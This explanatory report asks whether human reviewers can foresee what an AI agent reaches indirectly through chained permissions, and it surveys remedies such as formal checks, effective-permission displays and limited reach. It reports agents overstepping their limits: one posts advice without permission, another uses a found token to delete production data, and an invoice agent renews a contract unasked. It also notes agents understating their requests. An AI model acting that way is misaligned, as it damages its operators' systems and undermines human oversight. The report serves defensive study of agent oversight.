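# Can human reviewers judge what an AI agent can reach indirectly?

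## What indirect reach is and who is asked to judge it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and carries them out through software tools. An organisation limits an agent by granting it permissions, much as it does with an employee's computer account. A *stated permission* is a permission as written in a rule or shown on a settings screen, such as "may edit the documentation repository". Several rules usually apply to the same agent, and they can conflict. The *effective permission* is the access that results when the system combines all the rules, the agent's group memberships and the order in which rules override one another.

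An agent can often do more than either of these covers. A file that it may edit can hold instructions for another program, and a folder that it may read can hold a password. *Indirect reach* is what an agent can read, change or cause through two or more linked steps, beyond what is listed in its own permissions. Much of this reach is intended. For example, when an agent corrects a help page and the correction appears on the public website an hour later, the agent has reached the website indirectly, which was the purpose of letting it edit the page. A person who approves an agent therefore has to work out where its access leads and whether anyone intended that, not just notice that it leads somewhere else.

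Indirect reach concerns what can happen, not what the agent is allowed to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, similarly distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the operations its user has authorised. An agent that can do more than its user has authorised may *overreach*, or act outside the task it was given. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security officers, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

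The same guide defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something independent has to decide again. By this measure, a human decision limits what the agent can do alone, but only if the reviewer understands what the agent could do once approved.

### Inheritance, execution and influence

Indirect reach comes about in three ways, and they call for different knowledge on the reviewer's part.

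*Inheritance* is access an agent gets through a group it belongs to, a role it holds, the account of the person who built it, or a broad rule that overrides a narrow one. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who work on AI governance at companies expanding their use of agents. One, who works in healthcare, described an employee with clearance for patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no clearance. The agent runs with its creator's rights, so the colleague can get the records by asking it. The colleague's own permissions have not changed, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

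*Execution* happens when a permitted command runs code that the reviewer has not seen. "Run the tests" looks harmless, but the command runs whatever is in the project's test files, along with any outside components they load. Reading those components beforehand is not enough, because their code can change after the review. GitHub, a service where developers store code and run automated jobs, warns in its security guidance that an attacker who gets into a component's repository can move its version label to different code.

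*Influence* covers cases in which the agent writes something and a pipeline, a person or another agent acts on it. (A pipeline is a chain of automated jobs that tests, builds or publishes software.) The agent doesn't need access to the thing that changes. At Meta in March 2026, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee with wider access than the agent followed the flawed advice and exposed large amounts of company data, for more than two hours, to engineers who had no right to see it.

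### A documentation repository and a billing database

Real paths usually mix the three. Suppose a company lets a customer-support agent edit the repository that holds its help pages, so that the agent can fix pages that confuse customers. Whenever a file in the repository changes, a machine called a runner builds the website from the files, using scripts stored in the same repository. To publish the site, the runner can assume a publishing role, which temporarily gives it that role's rights. The role can read the company's secrets store, a protected service for passwords and keys, which contains the password to the billing database.

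A *permission graph* is a diagram or data structure whose nodes are identities, tools and resources and whose links show what can act on what. In this case, the graph is a single line from the support agent to the documentation repository, then to the runner, the publishing role, the secrets store and the billing password. A path through such a graph counts only if each step supplies what the next one needs. If the agent could only read the repository, the path would stop there, because reading a script does not change what the runner executes.

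The agent can directly reach only the files in the repository, including scripts. Indirectly, it can run any commands it chooses on the runner. Through those commands it can do everything the publishing role can do, such as replace the public website, and read every secret the role can read. One of those secrets is the billing password, which lets the agent read or alter customers' payment records if the database accepts connections from the runner. All three sources contribute to this indirect reach. The agent influences the build by writing to the repository, the build runs scripts that nobody read when approving the build, and those scripts inherit the role's rights.

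Five people could have approved this path, one link each.

| Link | Who approves it | What that person has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may edit the documentation repository | Head of support | Quicker corrections to help pages |
| The build runs the repository's scripts | Documentation engineer | Turning text files into a website |
| The runner may assume the publishing role | Platform engineer | Putting the site online without manual work |
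| The publishing role can read the secrets store | Cloud administrator | Fetching the key for the web host |
| The store holds the billing password | Billing engineer | Keeping the password out of the source code |

None of the five was careless. The billing engineer followed standard advice, and the platform engineer may well have done so too, since GitHub recommends letting automated jobs log in to a cloud provider directly so that a company can stop storing long-lived passwords for them. The danger lies in the sequence, which no one person approved. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) builds a graph of how agents can influence one another and makes the general point that each permission in such a chain may look harmless while the whole configuration is risky.

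The order of the approvals also matters. If the agent was added last, the other four people made their decisions when only a few trusted writers could edit the help pages, and the head of support extended all four decisions to a language model without knowing they existed. If the billing password was added last, the agent's reach grew even though nobody changed the agent or its settings, and a review that had correctly traced the whole path a month earlier would be out of date.

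The example is invented, but its links are ordinary. GitHub has a shorter route, since anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it, and the jobs in one automated run can interfere with each other. People who run agents seem aware that they lack a picture of such connections. One practitioner told Elsayed and Jones about wanting what amounts to a permission graph, which would show an application's direct abilities, then those of the second and third degree, and let the user click through from one agent to the next.

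### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent followed a path of this kind and did serious damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one elsewhere among the company's files, sent the command, and deleted production data, all in nine seconds.

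PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane said that the company had "no idea" the token could also delete volumes, and that the screen where they made it gave no warning. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had account scope, the broadest kind that Railway issues, with access to everything in every workspace the customer belonged to. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make it obvious which to choose and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. The two companies had reason to blame each other, so their agreement that the process was unclear is good evidence that it was.

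A second detail in the Railway account would have misled even a careful reviewer. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. A reviewer who knew the product from the dashboard would reasonably have assumed that the agent's deletion could be undone too. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

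*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours and that rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records. Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the data had been restored. Much of the press coverage focused on the "confession" the agent wrote when Crane asked it for an explanation. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a language model will produce a plausible account of its conduct on request. How the agent reached the database is better documented. It needed only to read local files and send a request over the network, which are ordinary abilities for a coding agent, and a token that its owners associated with domain names gave it the necessary access. The case cannot settle whether a reviewer who looked for this path would have found it, because the people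 who stored the token did not suspect there was anything to look for.

### Four review tasks

Companies put people at several points where they might catch such a path. An arrangement in which an agent needs a person's approval before taking some steps is called *human in the loop*, a term that covers different jobs. In a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, reported by Elsayed and Jones, 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical" to trusting agents. But a reviewer sees only what a particular screen shows and has to infer the rest.

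An *access review* is a periodic check in which people confirm or revoke existing permissions. The reviewer sees a list of the agent's groups and roles, perhaps with the date each was last used, and has to infer whether the agent still needs each one and what access they give in combination. These reviews are needed because agent identities accumulate permissions over time if nobody governs them, according to Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents*. Microsoft's identity system requires every agent to have a human sponsor, a business representative who is responsible for the agent's purpose and access reviews but has no technical administrative access. Technical owners manage the agent's setup and credentials. The sponsor is well placed to judge whether the agent is still needed, but poorly placed to judge what a role can reach, because that depends on systems the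 sponsor does not run. Microsoft also says that reviewers often lack the records and time to decide, though it says this while introducing an AI product meant to help them.

*Code review* is a person's check of a proposed change to a program before it joins the main version. The reviewer sees the lines that the agent added and removed, but has to infer what the whole program will do with them when it runs, and with whose rights. On GitHub, the person who set the company's coding agent, Copilot, to work cannot supply the required approval alone, so another person must review the change. Before that, someone must click "Approve and run workflows" to start automated jobs on Copilot's changes, a decision that is easy to underrate. GitHub tells that person to inspect the changes first, because the jobs can be privileged and can reach secrets. It advises special care with the directory that holds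 the workflow files, but in the documentation example the harmful line could sit in a build script outside that directory. A reviewer who clicks the button only to see whether the tests pass also lets the agent's code run.

Even that click is now optional. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators allow the jobs to start without approval. According to the announcement, waiting for a person slows down the agent's work, and running without one carries a risk.

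In a *plan review*, a person checks the agent's intended steps before it runs. This reviewer has an advantage over the others because seeing the steps together might reveal a bad combination. But the plan is written in ordinary language and is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. The plan "summarise the records" fits both options. The agent may also choose a tool only after seeing some results, when the review is already over.

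*Action approval* is a person's yes or no to one action that an agent proposes while it works. It is the most concrete of the four tasks, and researchers have begun to test how well people perform it. The approver sees the exact command or message and its recipient or target, but must infer what it will set off and how it will combine with what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang note that a single action can trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, where a person must approve each reply before it is sent. This approval step controls only the sending of replies. The agent has already read sensitive records by then, and their contents could still leave through any other route it is permitted to use.

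When the four reviewers assess the support agent, the sponsor sees the permission "documentation repository: write". The code reviewer sees a few changed lines in a script that resizes images, and the plan reviewer reads that the agent will correct the refunds page and rebuild the site. The action approver gets a request to upload two files to the repository. To object for the right reason, any of them would have to know that the runner can assume the publishing role and that this role can read the secrets store. Those facts are in settings that other teams maintain.

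## Four answers to the question and where they part

The people who approved the support agent lacked facts that other teams held, but they might still have missed the path to the billing password with those facts. Researchers and companies disagree about whether having the facts is enough, and so about what to do. Their views come down to four answers, each of which explains why reviewers miss indirect reach and proposes a remedy. Many authors draw on more than one.

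### Let a formal check decide

On this view, people cannot trace such chains reliably, however good their information, and a computer should do it instead. A reviewer can show that the support agent can reach the billing password by finding one path, but has to rule out every path to show that it cannot. Searching for an hour and finding nothing does not rule them all out. If an agent can affect ten things, each of those can affect ten others, and so on, there are 100,000 paths to rule out after five steps.

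The next premise is that each step follows an explicit rule. For example, a setting determines whether the runner may assume the publishing role. A program can apply thousands of such rules and keep track of the results. *Reachability analysis* computes every node or state an agent can reach from a starting point by following permitted steps.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) argues for a related check, a tool that verifies access rules. Programmers usually test a rule by trying some requests, but an agent that writes rules can fit them to those tests and still get other requests wrong. The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for any request that breaks a stated requirement. In one example, the requirement is that nobody can start a privileged program in the live system without approval or administrator status. The rules check for both, but an earlier rule already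 allows every privileged program. The tool finds this gap and prints a request that would get through. A human reader might see the approval check and stop there. The example covers only one set of rules, but a chain across several systems gives the reader more places to stop too early.

Speed is another reason to rely on computation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes pressure to build security into the structure of systems instead of having people verify each change. It also warns against simply giving the review to a second agent, which would probably add less protection than a second human reviewer, who knows different things and makes different mistakes.

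Concluding that the check should decide, rather than inform a person who decides, also requires assuming that people will be wrong more often than right when they overrule it. Few go that far, although *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks ambiguous requests without referring them to anyone.

If people cannot trace chains, reviewers would miss paths even with a complete and readable diagram, plenty of time and a reward for accuracy. They would miss more as the chains grew longer and began to branch. If reviewers matched the computer on diagrams as large as a real company's, that would refute the claim.

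### Show reviewers results instead of rules

A more ordinary reason for the failures may be that the screen shows rules and leaves the reviewer to work out their combined effect. A policy lists groups, roles and exceptions, but the reviewer wants to know whether the agent can alter payment records. A computer can work that out from the policy before the review starts. The argument also assumes that people are good at recognising an unwelcome outcome once they see it. If the screen showed the head of support the message "this permission would let the agent read the billing password", he or she could object without having heard of the runner.

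The PocketOS deletion fits this account, since the screen where the company created its token did not show that the token could delete a volume. The idea is older than AI agents. Maxion and Reeder built a screen for file permissions that displays the effective permission.

NVIDIA uses this approach in OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. When the sandbox blocks a network request, the agent can propose a new rule. In a design proposal, OpenShell's developers considered having reviewers read the raw policy or trust the agent's own explanation of the change. They rejected relying on the explanation because a confused or compromised agent can understate what it is asking for. Instead, a program called the policy prover compares what the rules allow before and after the change and lists what is new. If the list shows that the agent would be able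 to write to GitHub with a particular program, for instance, the reviewer can ask whether the task requires that. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, the documentation for the approval feature, tells developers to approve a rule only if it matches the access they intend to grant, and to treat the agent's rationale as supporting context.

This is only a partial answer, because the prover lists the destinations and kinds of request that an agent gains, but not what the receiving service will do with a file. In the documentation example, it would report that the agent can write to the repository, which the head of support already knew.

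To test the idea, an experimenter would keep the reviewers, the policies and the time the same and change only the display. If the idea is right, errors should fall and should no longer depend on the length of a chain, because the display already shows where the chain leads. But the task has to require judgment. If the screen states that the agent can read the billing password, asking reviewers whether it can tests only whether they can read the screen. It would count against the account if reviewers who saw correct results still approved outcomes that they had earlier said they did not want.

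### Ask less often and ask better

A third group of authors thinks that reviewers could make these judgments if companies did not wear out their attention on requests that hardly matter. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, made an economic version of this argument long before companies used agents like these. They treat human attention as a scarce resource that many programs draw on. Each false alarm or needless question from one program leaves less attention for the others, with no penalty for the program that caused it. They even discuss a tax on the use of attention.

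The incentives are worse with agents. Most requests are harmless, so approving is nearly always right, and refusing holds up the reviewer's own work. Quick approval is therefore a sensible habit for most requests, but it lets the rare harmful one through. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined popular commercial agents and found that they tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little control over. They also cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore be relying on approvals given out of fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*,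 models a case in which sending every action to a reviewer is less safe than sending fewer, though the result depends on the fatigue that the model assumes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to get a task done and supervise the agent at the same time. Supervision means keeping track of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

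The argument so far is about effort. Mitchell and colleagues add the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. A documentation engineer who has approved an agent's build scripts for a year without writing any might no longer recognise a harmful line, even with time to read carefully.

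They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make later reviews even shallower. This would make indirect reach especially hard to spot, because the easiest way to make a plan skimmable is to leave out the intermediate steps.

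Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose much more than fewer prompts. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Software could check whatever needs no judgment, and an agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting all of it for review. Companies could plant known errors to see whether anyone notices, and could have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations would be enough. But they reply that explanations can themselves be wrong and rely on abilities that using agents weakens, and that no interface can make up for a session that has gone on too long.

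Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Researchers have documented developers taking shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, but much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and research on tasks such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. It is reasonable to infer from all this that approving agents' actions makes someone worse at tracing where those actions lead, but that inference needs its own test.

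If reviewers miss indirect paths because their attention is limited, a rested reviewer with few requests and a stake in the outcome should find paths that a tired one misses on the same screen. Accuracy should also fall during a long session and rise with the reward. If careful, well-paid people reviewing a single request miss the same paths, asking reviewers less often will not help much. The claim that reviewers lose skill over time is harder to refute, because an experiment lasting one afternoon would not show a decline over months.

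### Keep reach small and actions reversible

Another answer is to stop expecting anyone to trace long chains. An agent is easier to review when it can reach less, and the company decides how much it can reach. The company could keep the billing password out of any store that the publishing role can read, so that the path from the help pages ends at the website. Mistakes will still happen, so the company should also limit the damage they do, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

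*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea of small reach to agents that delegate work to other agents. A delegating agent must pass on only the access the task requires, never its full authority, and access to sensitive systems should last no longer than the task. Parisel extends *least privilege*, the principle that an account should hold only the permissions its job requires, to what he calls least autonomy. His method also counts what an agent could do through other agents it can influence. It limits how widely this combined authority may spread across the company, and it allows high-impact influence between agents only where a policy explicitly permits it.

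To make actions reversible, *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the system's state before any destructive action and restoring it if the action proves harmful. This covers only what the system itself controls. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the proposal relies on human approval, so reviewers still have to judge the hardest cases.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows that exact restoration has three requirements: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acts for the company must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Permission to use a tool doesn't guarantee any of these. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file could also erase edits that somebody else had made since. If the support agent's build script sent payment records to a stranger, the company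 could change the database password, but it could not undo the disclosure.

It is hard to verify that an agent's reach is small, because the claim covers every path the agent could take. Limiting each permission separately does not establish it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, lists limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A person or a program still has to trace the chains of actions to find out whether they are short, and do so again whenever the settings change.

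A test of this proposal should measure damage and completed work as well as reviewers' accuracy. If agents have narrow access and their mistakes can be undone, harm should fall even if reviewers get no better at foreseeing it. The proposal fails if these limits prevent agents from doing useful work, if staff respond by granting broader access, or if most of the serious harm comes from disclosure.

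### Which answers fit together

Showing reviewers the results requires computing them first, so people who want to show results need much the same analysis as people who want to let the analysis decide. OpenShell's design combines both approaches and also tries to ask for review less often. A change can take effect without review only if the prover finds no new access of the kinds it tracks and the sandbox's settings allow automatic approval. Every other change goes to a person or a reviewing agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the prover holds for human review any change that grants new "credentialed reach", which is access to a destination where the agent can use a password or key.

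Other combinations conflict. An agent with narrow permissions often runs into its limits, and if it asks a person for more access each time, it produces the flood of requests that Böhme and Grossklags warned about. Reviewing actions in batches interrupts the reviewer less often but gives them a longer sequence to trace. A company also cannot give a formal check the final word if a person may overrule it.

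### The four disagreements

It is hard to test whether reviewers fail because of their reasoning or because of how the facts are presented, since a display can help by making the facts readable or by drawing the conclusion for the reader. An experimenter would need to compare how reviewers do with the original settings, a clear diagram of the same facts, and a list of everything the agent can reach. Improvement with the diagram would suggest that presentation was the problem, while improvement only with the list would suggest that reasoning was, even though a better display solved it.

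When a reviewer approves a dangerous request in two seconds, the approval doesn't show whether effort or ability was the limit. Companies need to know which it was, because rest, rewards and fewer requests do little for someone who cannot follow the chain, while an elaborate analysis may be wasted on someone who would have found the path in ten minutes. A fair test of ability also has to supply the facts, since the head of support may reason well but not know that the runner exists. Mitchell and colleagues' account makes effort and ability harder to separate, because it holds that too little effort now leads to too little ability later.

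Trust in a formal check also depends on whether its model of the deployment can be complete enough. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write access rules and then verifies them against a plan. The verification covers every requirement in the plan, but the rules match what the organisation wants only as far as the plan does. Parisel's model, by contrast, is deliberately overinclusive and treats any two agents that can communicate as able to influence each other. It is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes every possible path of influence between agents and therefore also some that cannot occur.

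Sceptics can point to PocketOS, where a map based on what the owners believed about their token would have shown it reaching only domain names. Defenders can answer that a map based on Railway's actual rules would have included the deletion, and that the people at PocketOS did not know about the link either. An incomplete map is a reason to prefer human judgment only where people know about the missing links.

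Finally, someone has to decide which reachable outcomes are unacceptable. Google's tool checks requirements that people write. Parisel leaves it to the owner of the security policy to say how much influence is too much and which parts of a company must stay separate. OpenShell's developers chose not to make the prover grade severity, because sending data to GitHub may be routine in one workflow and suspicious in another. Michael and Roesner doubt that one rule can suit everyone. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who wants the details sent to nobody.

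Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. This is weak evidence about people, but the five who approved the support agent's path could easily disagree in the same way. The platform engineer may accept that anyone who edits the help pages can replace the public website, since the pipeline exists to publish edits. The billing engineer is unlikely to accept that the same access leads to customers' payment records. The company has not said which of them can stop the deployment.

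## Access policies: the rules reviewers read and the access that results

Before reviewers can follow an agent's access from one system to the next, they have to know what the agent can do in a single system. This is hard because the answer depends on several rules at once, and many screens show those rules separately. Researchers were testing people on this problem long before companies deployed AI agents, first with file permissions and later with cloud storage. Their experiments also test whether reviewers do better when they see the resulting access instead of the rules.

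### Why Wesley can write to the file

*Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, Purdue University's information security centre, gives an example from Windows XP. A user called Wesley belongs to a group called ProjectF. An administrator who opens a file's permissions and selects Wesley's name sees that he can read the file but apparently not write to it, although he can write to it because ProjectF has write access.

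Windows determines Wesley's access by collecting the rules for the file that name him or a group he belongs to. His own rule lets him read the file, and the group's rule lets him write to it. Windows combines these grants and checks for a rule that denies write access, which would override the group's grant, but there isn't one. The write box on Wesley's own screen is empty, which means only that his own rule doesn't grant write access. Another rule still can. Wesley's effective permission is therefore to read and write, although his stated permission is only to read.

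The administrator's mistake is easy to make because the screen lists rules one by one, without showing who belongs to which group or which rules affect each other. According to CERIAS, user studies confirmed that many people who set permissions misread this policy. If Wesley were an agent, a reviewer who checked only the agent's own entry would miss its write access in the same way.

Cloud services use different rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) refuses a request unless at least one statement in the policy allows it and no statement denies it. This rule is easy to state but can be awkward to apply. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants to make some songs and lyrics public. One statement in the policy lets anyone fetch any file. The other denies everyone access to any file that is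 *not* an MP3 in a particular song folder or a text file in a particular lyrics folder.

The first statement alone would make everything public, and the second grants no access because it is a denial. Together they make public exactly the songs and lyrics that the musician chose. A reader who stops after the first statement will think the whole store is public. Someone who sees "Deny" above a list of songs may think the policy blocks those songs, when they are the only ones it makes public.

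### Putting the result on the screen

In 2005, Maxion and Reeder tested the value of showing effective permissions by comparing their file-permission screen with the one in Windows XP. On one task, only 25% of participants succeeded with the Windows screen, compared with 100% with the new one.

Reeder later worked with another group on a more ambitious display, the Expandable Grid. It lists users and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Where a user's column crosses a file's row, small coloured squares stand for reading, writing, executing and deleting. A square is green if the user has that access, red if the user does not, and yellow if access varies among the members of a group or the contents of a folder. In Wesley's case, the square for writing would be green, whichever rule granted the access.

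*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 36 people in which the grid did far better than the Windows XP screen on a broad range of tasks. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009), a talk about the research, gives accuracy figures for nine kinds of task, each with a small and a large policy. The grid was more accurate in 13 of these 18 comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In two of the comparisons, nobody succeeded with the Windows screen, while 61% and 89% succeeded with the grid.

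Bauer points out a flaw in the comparison. The grid changed both how permissions were displayed and how conflicts between rules were settled, with the most recent rule taking precedence. Some of the improvement might have come from the new method of settling conflicts, so the team ran another experiment to separate the two effects.

### When two rules disagree

Two rules conflict when one allows a request and the other denies it. Windows settles most conflicts in one of two ways. If the rules apply to the same file but to different users or groups, the denial takes precedence. If one rule applies to a folder and the other to a file inside it, the file's rule takes precedence, even if it allows access.

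*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) proposes letting the more specific of two conflicting rules win wherever possible. A rule about a person beats a rule about a group, and a rule about a file beats a rule about its folder. A denial wins only when specificity does not resolve the conflict, for example when one rule is more specific about the person and the other about the file.

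The participants were 54 students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. Eighteen students used the grid with the new method, 18 used the grid with the Windows method, and 18 used the ordinary Windows screen with the Windows method. An answer counted as correct only if the final permissions met the goal and the participant had made no unnecessary changes.

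In one task, the participant had to let a teaching assistant called Jana edit a handout. Jana belonged to two groups, one with access to the file and one that was denied access. The obvious remedy is to add a rule that allows Jana herself to edit the file. This works under the new method, where a rule about Jana overrides a rule about her group because it is more specific, but it has no effect under the Windows method, where the group's denial overrides it. Under Windows, the participant has to remove Jana from the group that is denied access or change the rule for that whole group, and either step may unintentionally change other access.

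| Task | What the participant had to achieve | Grid, new method | Grid, Windows method | Windows screen and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Add him to a group that may not read certain files, but let him go on reading them | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | Demote him to student and end his access to the gradebook | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Remove him from a group and end his access to a folder's files | 94% | 39% | 0% |
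| Adria | Remove her from a group, but give her the same access as her fellow instructors | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Give her access that one of her groups denies | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | Give him access that one of his groups denies, with no change for other students | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The largest gap between the two methods on the same display was in Jana's task, where accuracy was 89% with the new method and 11% with the Windows method. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the published version, reports this as a difference of "up to 78%" and says that changing the method made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks. Across all six, accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary Windows, 41.7% with the grid and the Windows method, and 70.4% with the grid and the new method, so the grid alone added about eight percentage points and changing the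 method added almost 29 more.

The display thus had a much smaller effect than the 2005 comparison might suggest. In Jana's task, the grid even did worse than the ordinary screen when both used the Windows method. The grid showed plainly that Jana lacked access, but clicking the red square left it red because the new rule could not override the denial. Perhaps the grid encouraged participants to rely on clicking the square, which could not give her access.

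The Windows method was better for some tasks. Under the new method, when Kent moved from the teaching assistants to the students, his old personal permissions overrode the denial that applied to students, so he kept his access to the gradebook until somebody removed it. The Windows method ended that access automatically. Reeder and colleagues balanced the six tasks so that each method had the advantage in two and neither had it in the other two. They had no data on how often each situation occurs in real organisations, so a company cannot tell from the overall percentages which method would cause it fewer mistakes.

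The experimenter told participants that effective permissions could differ from the rules, but did not explain how the system resolved conflicts between rules. Participants who failed Jana's task may have reasoned sensibly from a wrong guess about which rule would take precedence. The study therefore does not show how well people can work out effective permissions when they know how the system resolves conflicts.

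### Writing a policy and reviewing one

All these participants were authors, who changed permissions to reach a goal, whereas a reviewer judges permissions that somebody else has set or proposed. Reeder and colleagues divide an author's work into noticing that the result is wrong and fixing it. A reviewer only has to notice, so authors' failure rates can make reviewing look harder than it is. The 11% in Jana's task is an example. Anyone looking at the red square could see that Jana lacked access, and the hard part was changing that.

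Kent's task is closer to a review. The instructions told participants that Kent should no longer have access to the gradebook, and the grid showed his remaining access in green. Half of them still got the task wrong. Some may have made an unrelated change, which also counted as an error, but 88% succeeded with the same display when the Windows method removed the access for them. Overlooked access probably explains much of the difference. The grid has about 500 names on each side, which makes about 250,000 cells, and a correct display helps only if the reviewer looks at the relevant cell.

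Vatsa and colleagues tested reviewing more directly. They built PolicySummarizer, a program that works out which files an AWS policy makes accessible. It translates the policy into a mathematical machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, then extracts a pattern that describes the files. Even a correct pattern can be too long to help a reader, and the one for the musician's short policy ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model therefore rewrites the pattern, in this case as one line naming the two folders and the two file types.

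A language model can explain a policy fluently and still misjudge what it allows, so PolicySummarizer checks the model's short pattern against the long, exact one. It counts the file names, up to a fixed length, that fit both patterns and divides by the number that fit either. If the result falls below a threshold chosen by the user, the program shows the long pattern instead. In tests on 546 AWS policies, the short pattern matched the long one perfectly in 497 cases, but in 27 the two had almost nothing in common. Reviewers of those 27 policies would not be shown a false summary, but they would have to read the long pattern.

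Vatsa and colleagues recruited 41 people for their user study through software engineering and academic networks, including graduate students and current or former software engineers. The participants were unpaid and completed an anonymous web survey. They rated their experience with AWS at about three out of five. Each played a security auditor and worked first from the policies in JSON, the text format AWS policies are written in, and then from the computed summaries.

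In one task, participants audited a policy that contained several narrow statements as decoys and one broad statement that opened every storage area, or "bucket", in the account. They had to list everything the policy made accessible and name one accessible location outside the bucket for reports. In the other task, they compared an old policy with a rewritten one and listed what access the rewrite had added and removed. The correct answer was "none" for both, because the two versions looked different but allowed exactly the same requests.

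| Question | Correct with JSON | Correct with summary | Authors' estimate for learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the policy make accessible? | 25 of 41 (61.0%) | 41 of 41 (100%) | 33 |
| Name an accessible location outside the reports bucket | 29 of 41 (70.7%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) | 35 |
| What access did the rewrite add? | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 39 of 41 (95.1%) | 29.5 |
| What access did the rewrite remove? | 16 of 41 (39.0%) | 38 of 41 (92.7%) | 28.5 |

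More people found one exposed location than understood that every bucket was exposed. Similarly, a reviewer deciding whether to approve access might find one unexpected permission, have it removed, and assume that the problem is solved.

Participants in the comparison made the opposite error, inferring different access from different text. A reviewer who does this at work will question harmless changes, which takes time and may lead colleagues to ignore the questions. But the task contained no dangerous addition, so the 43.9% result does not measure how often reviewers would miss one. The audit is better evidence of that, and 16 of the 41 in it failed to describe the full exposure.

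### How much the summaries helped

Everyone saw the JSON first and then the summary of the same policies. Vatsa and colleagues chose this order because anyone who saw the summary first would already know the answer when attempting the JSON. But people may do better on the second attempt simply because they have already thought about the problem.

To estimate this learning effect, Vatsa and colleagues used the question on which the summary had helped least. With JSON, 12 people could not name a location outside the reports bucket. With the summary, six more people answered correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vatsa and colleagues assumed that this increase came entirely from taking a second look, which would then correct half of all errors. They applied that rate to the other questions. On the audit, for example, a second look would correct 8 of the 16 wrong answers,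 for a total of 33 correct answers, but all 41 participants answered correctly with the summary. To explain the results on all three questions, a second look would have had to correct at least 88% of the errors.

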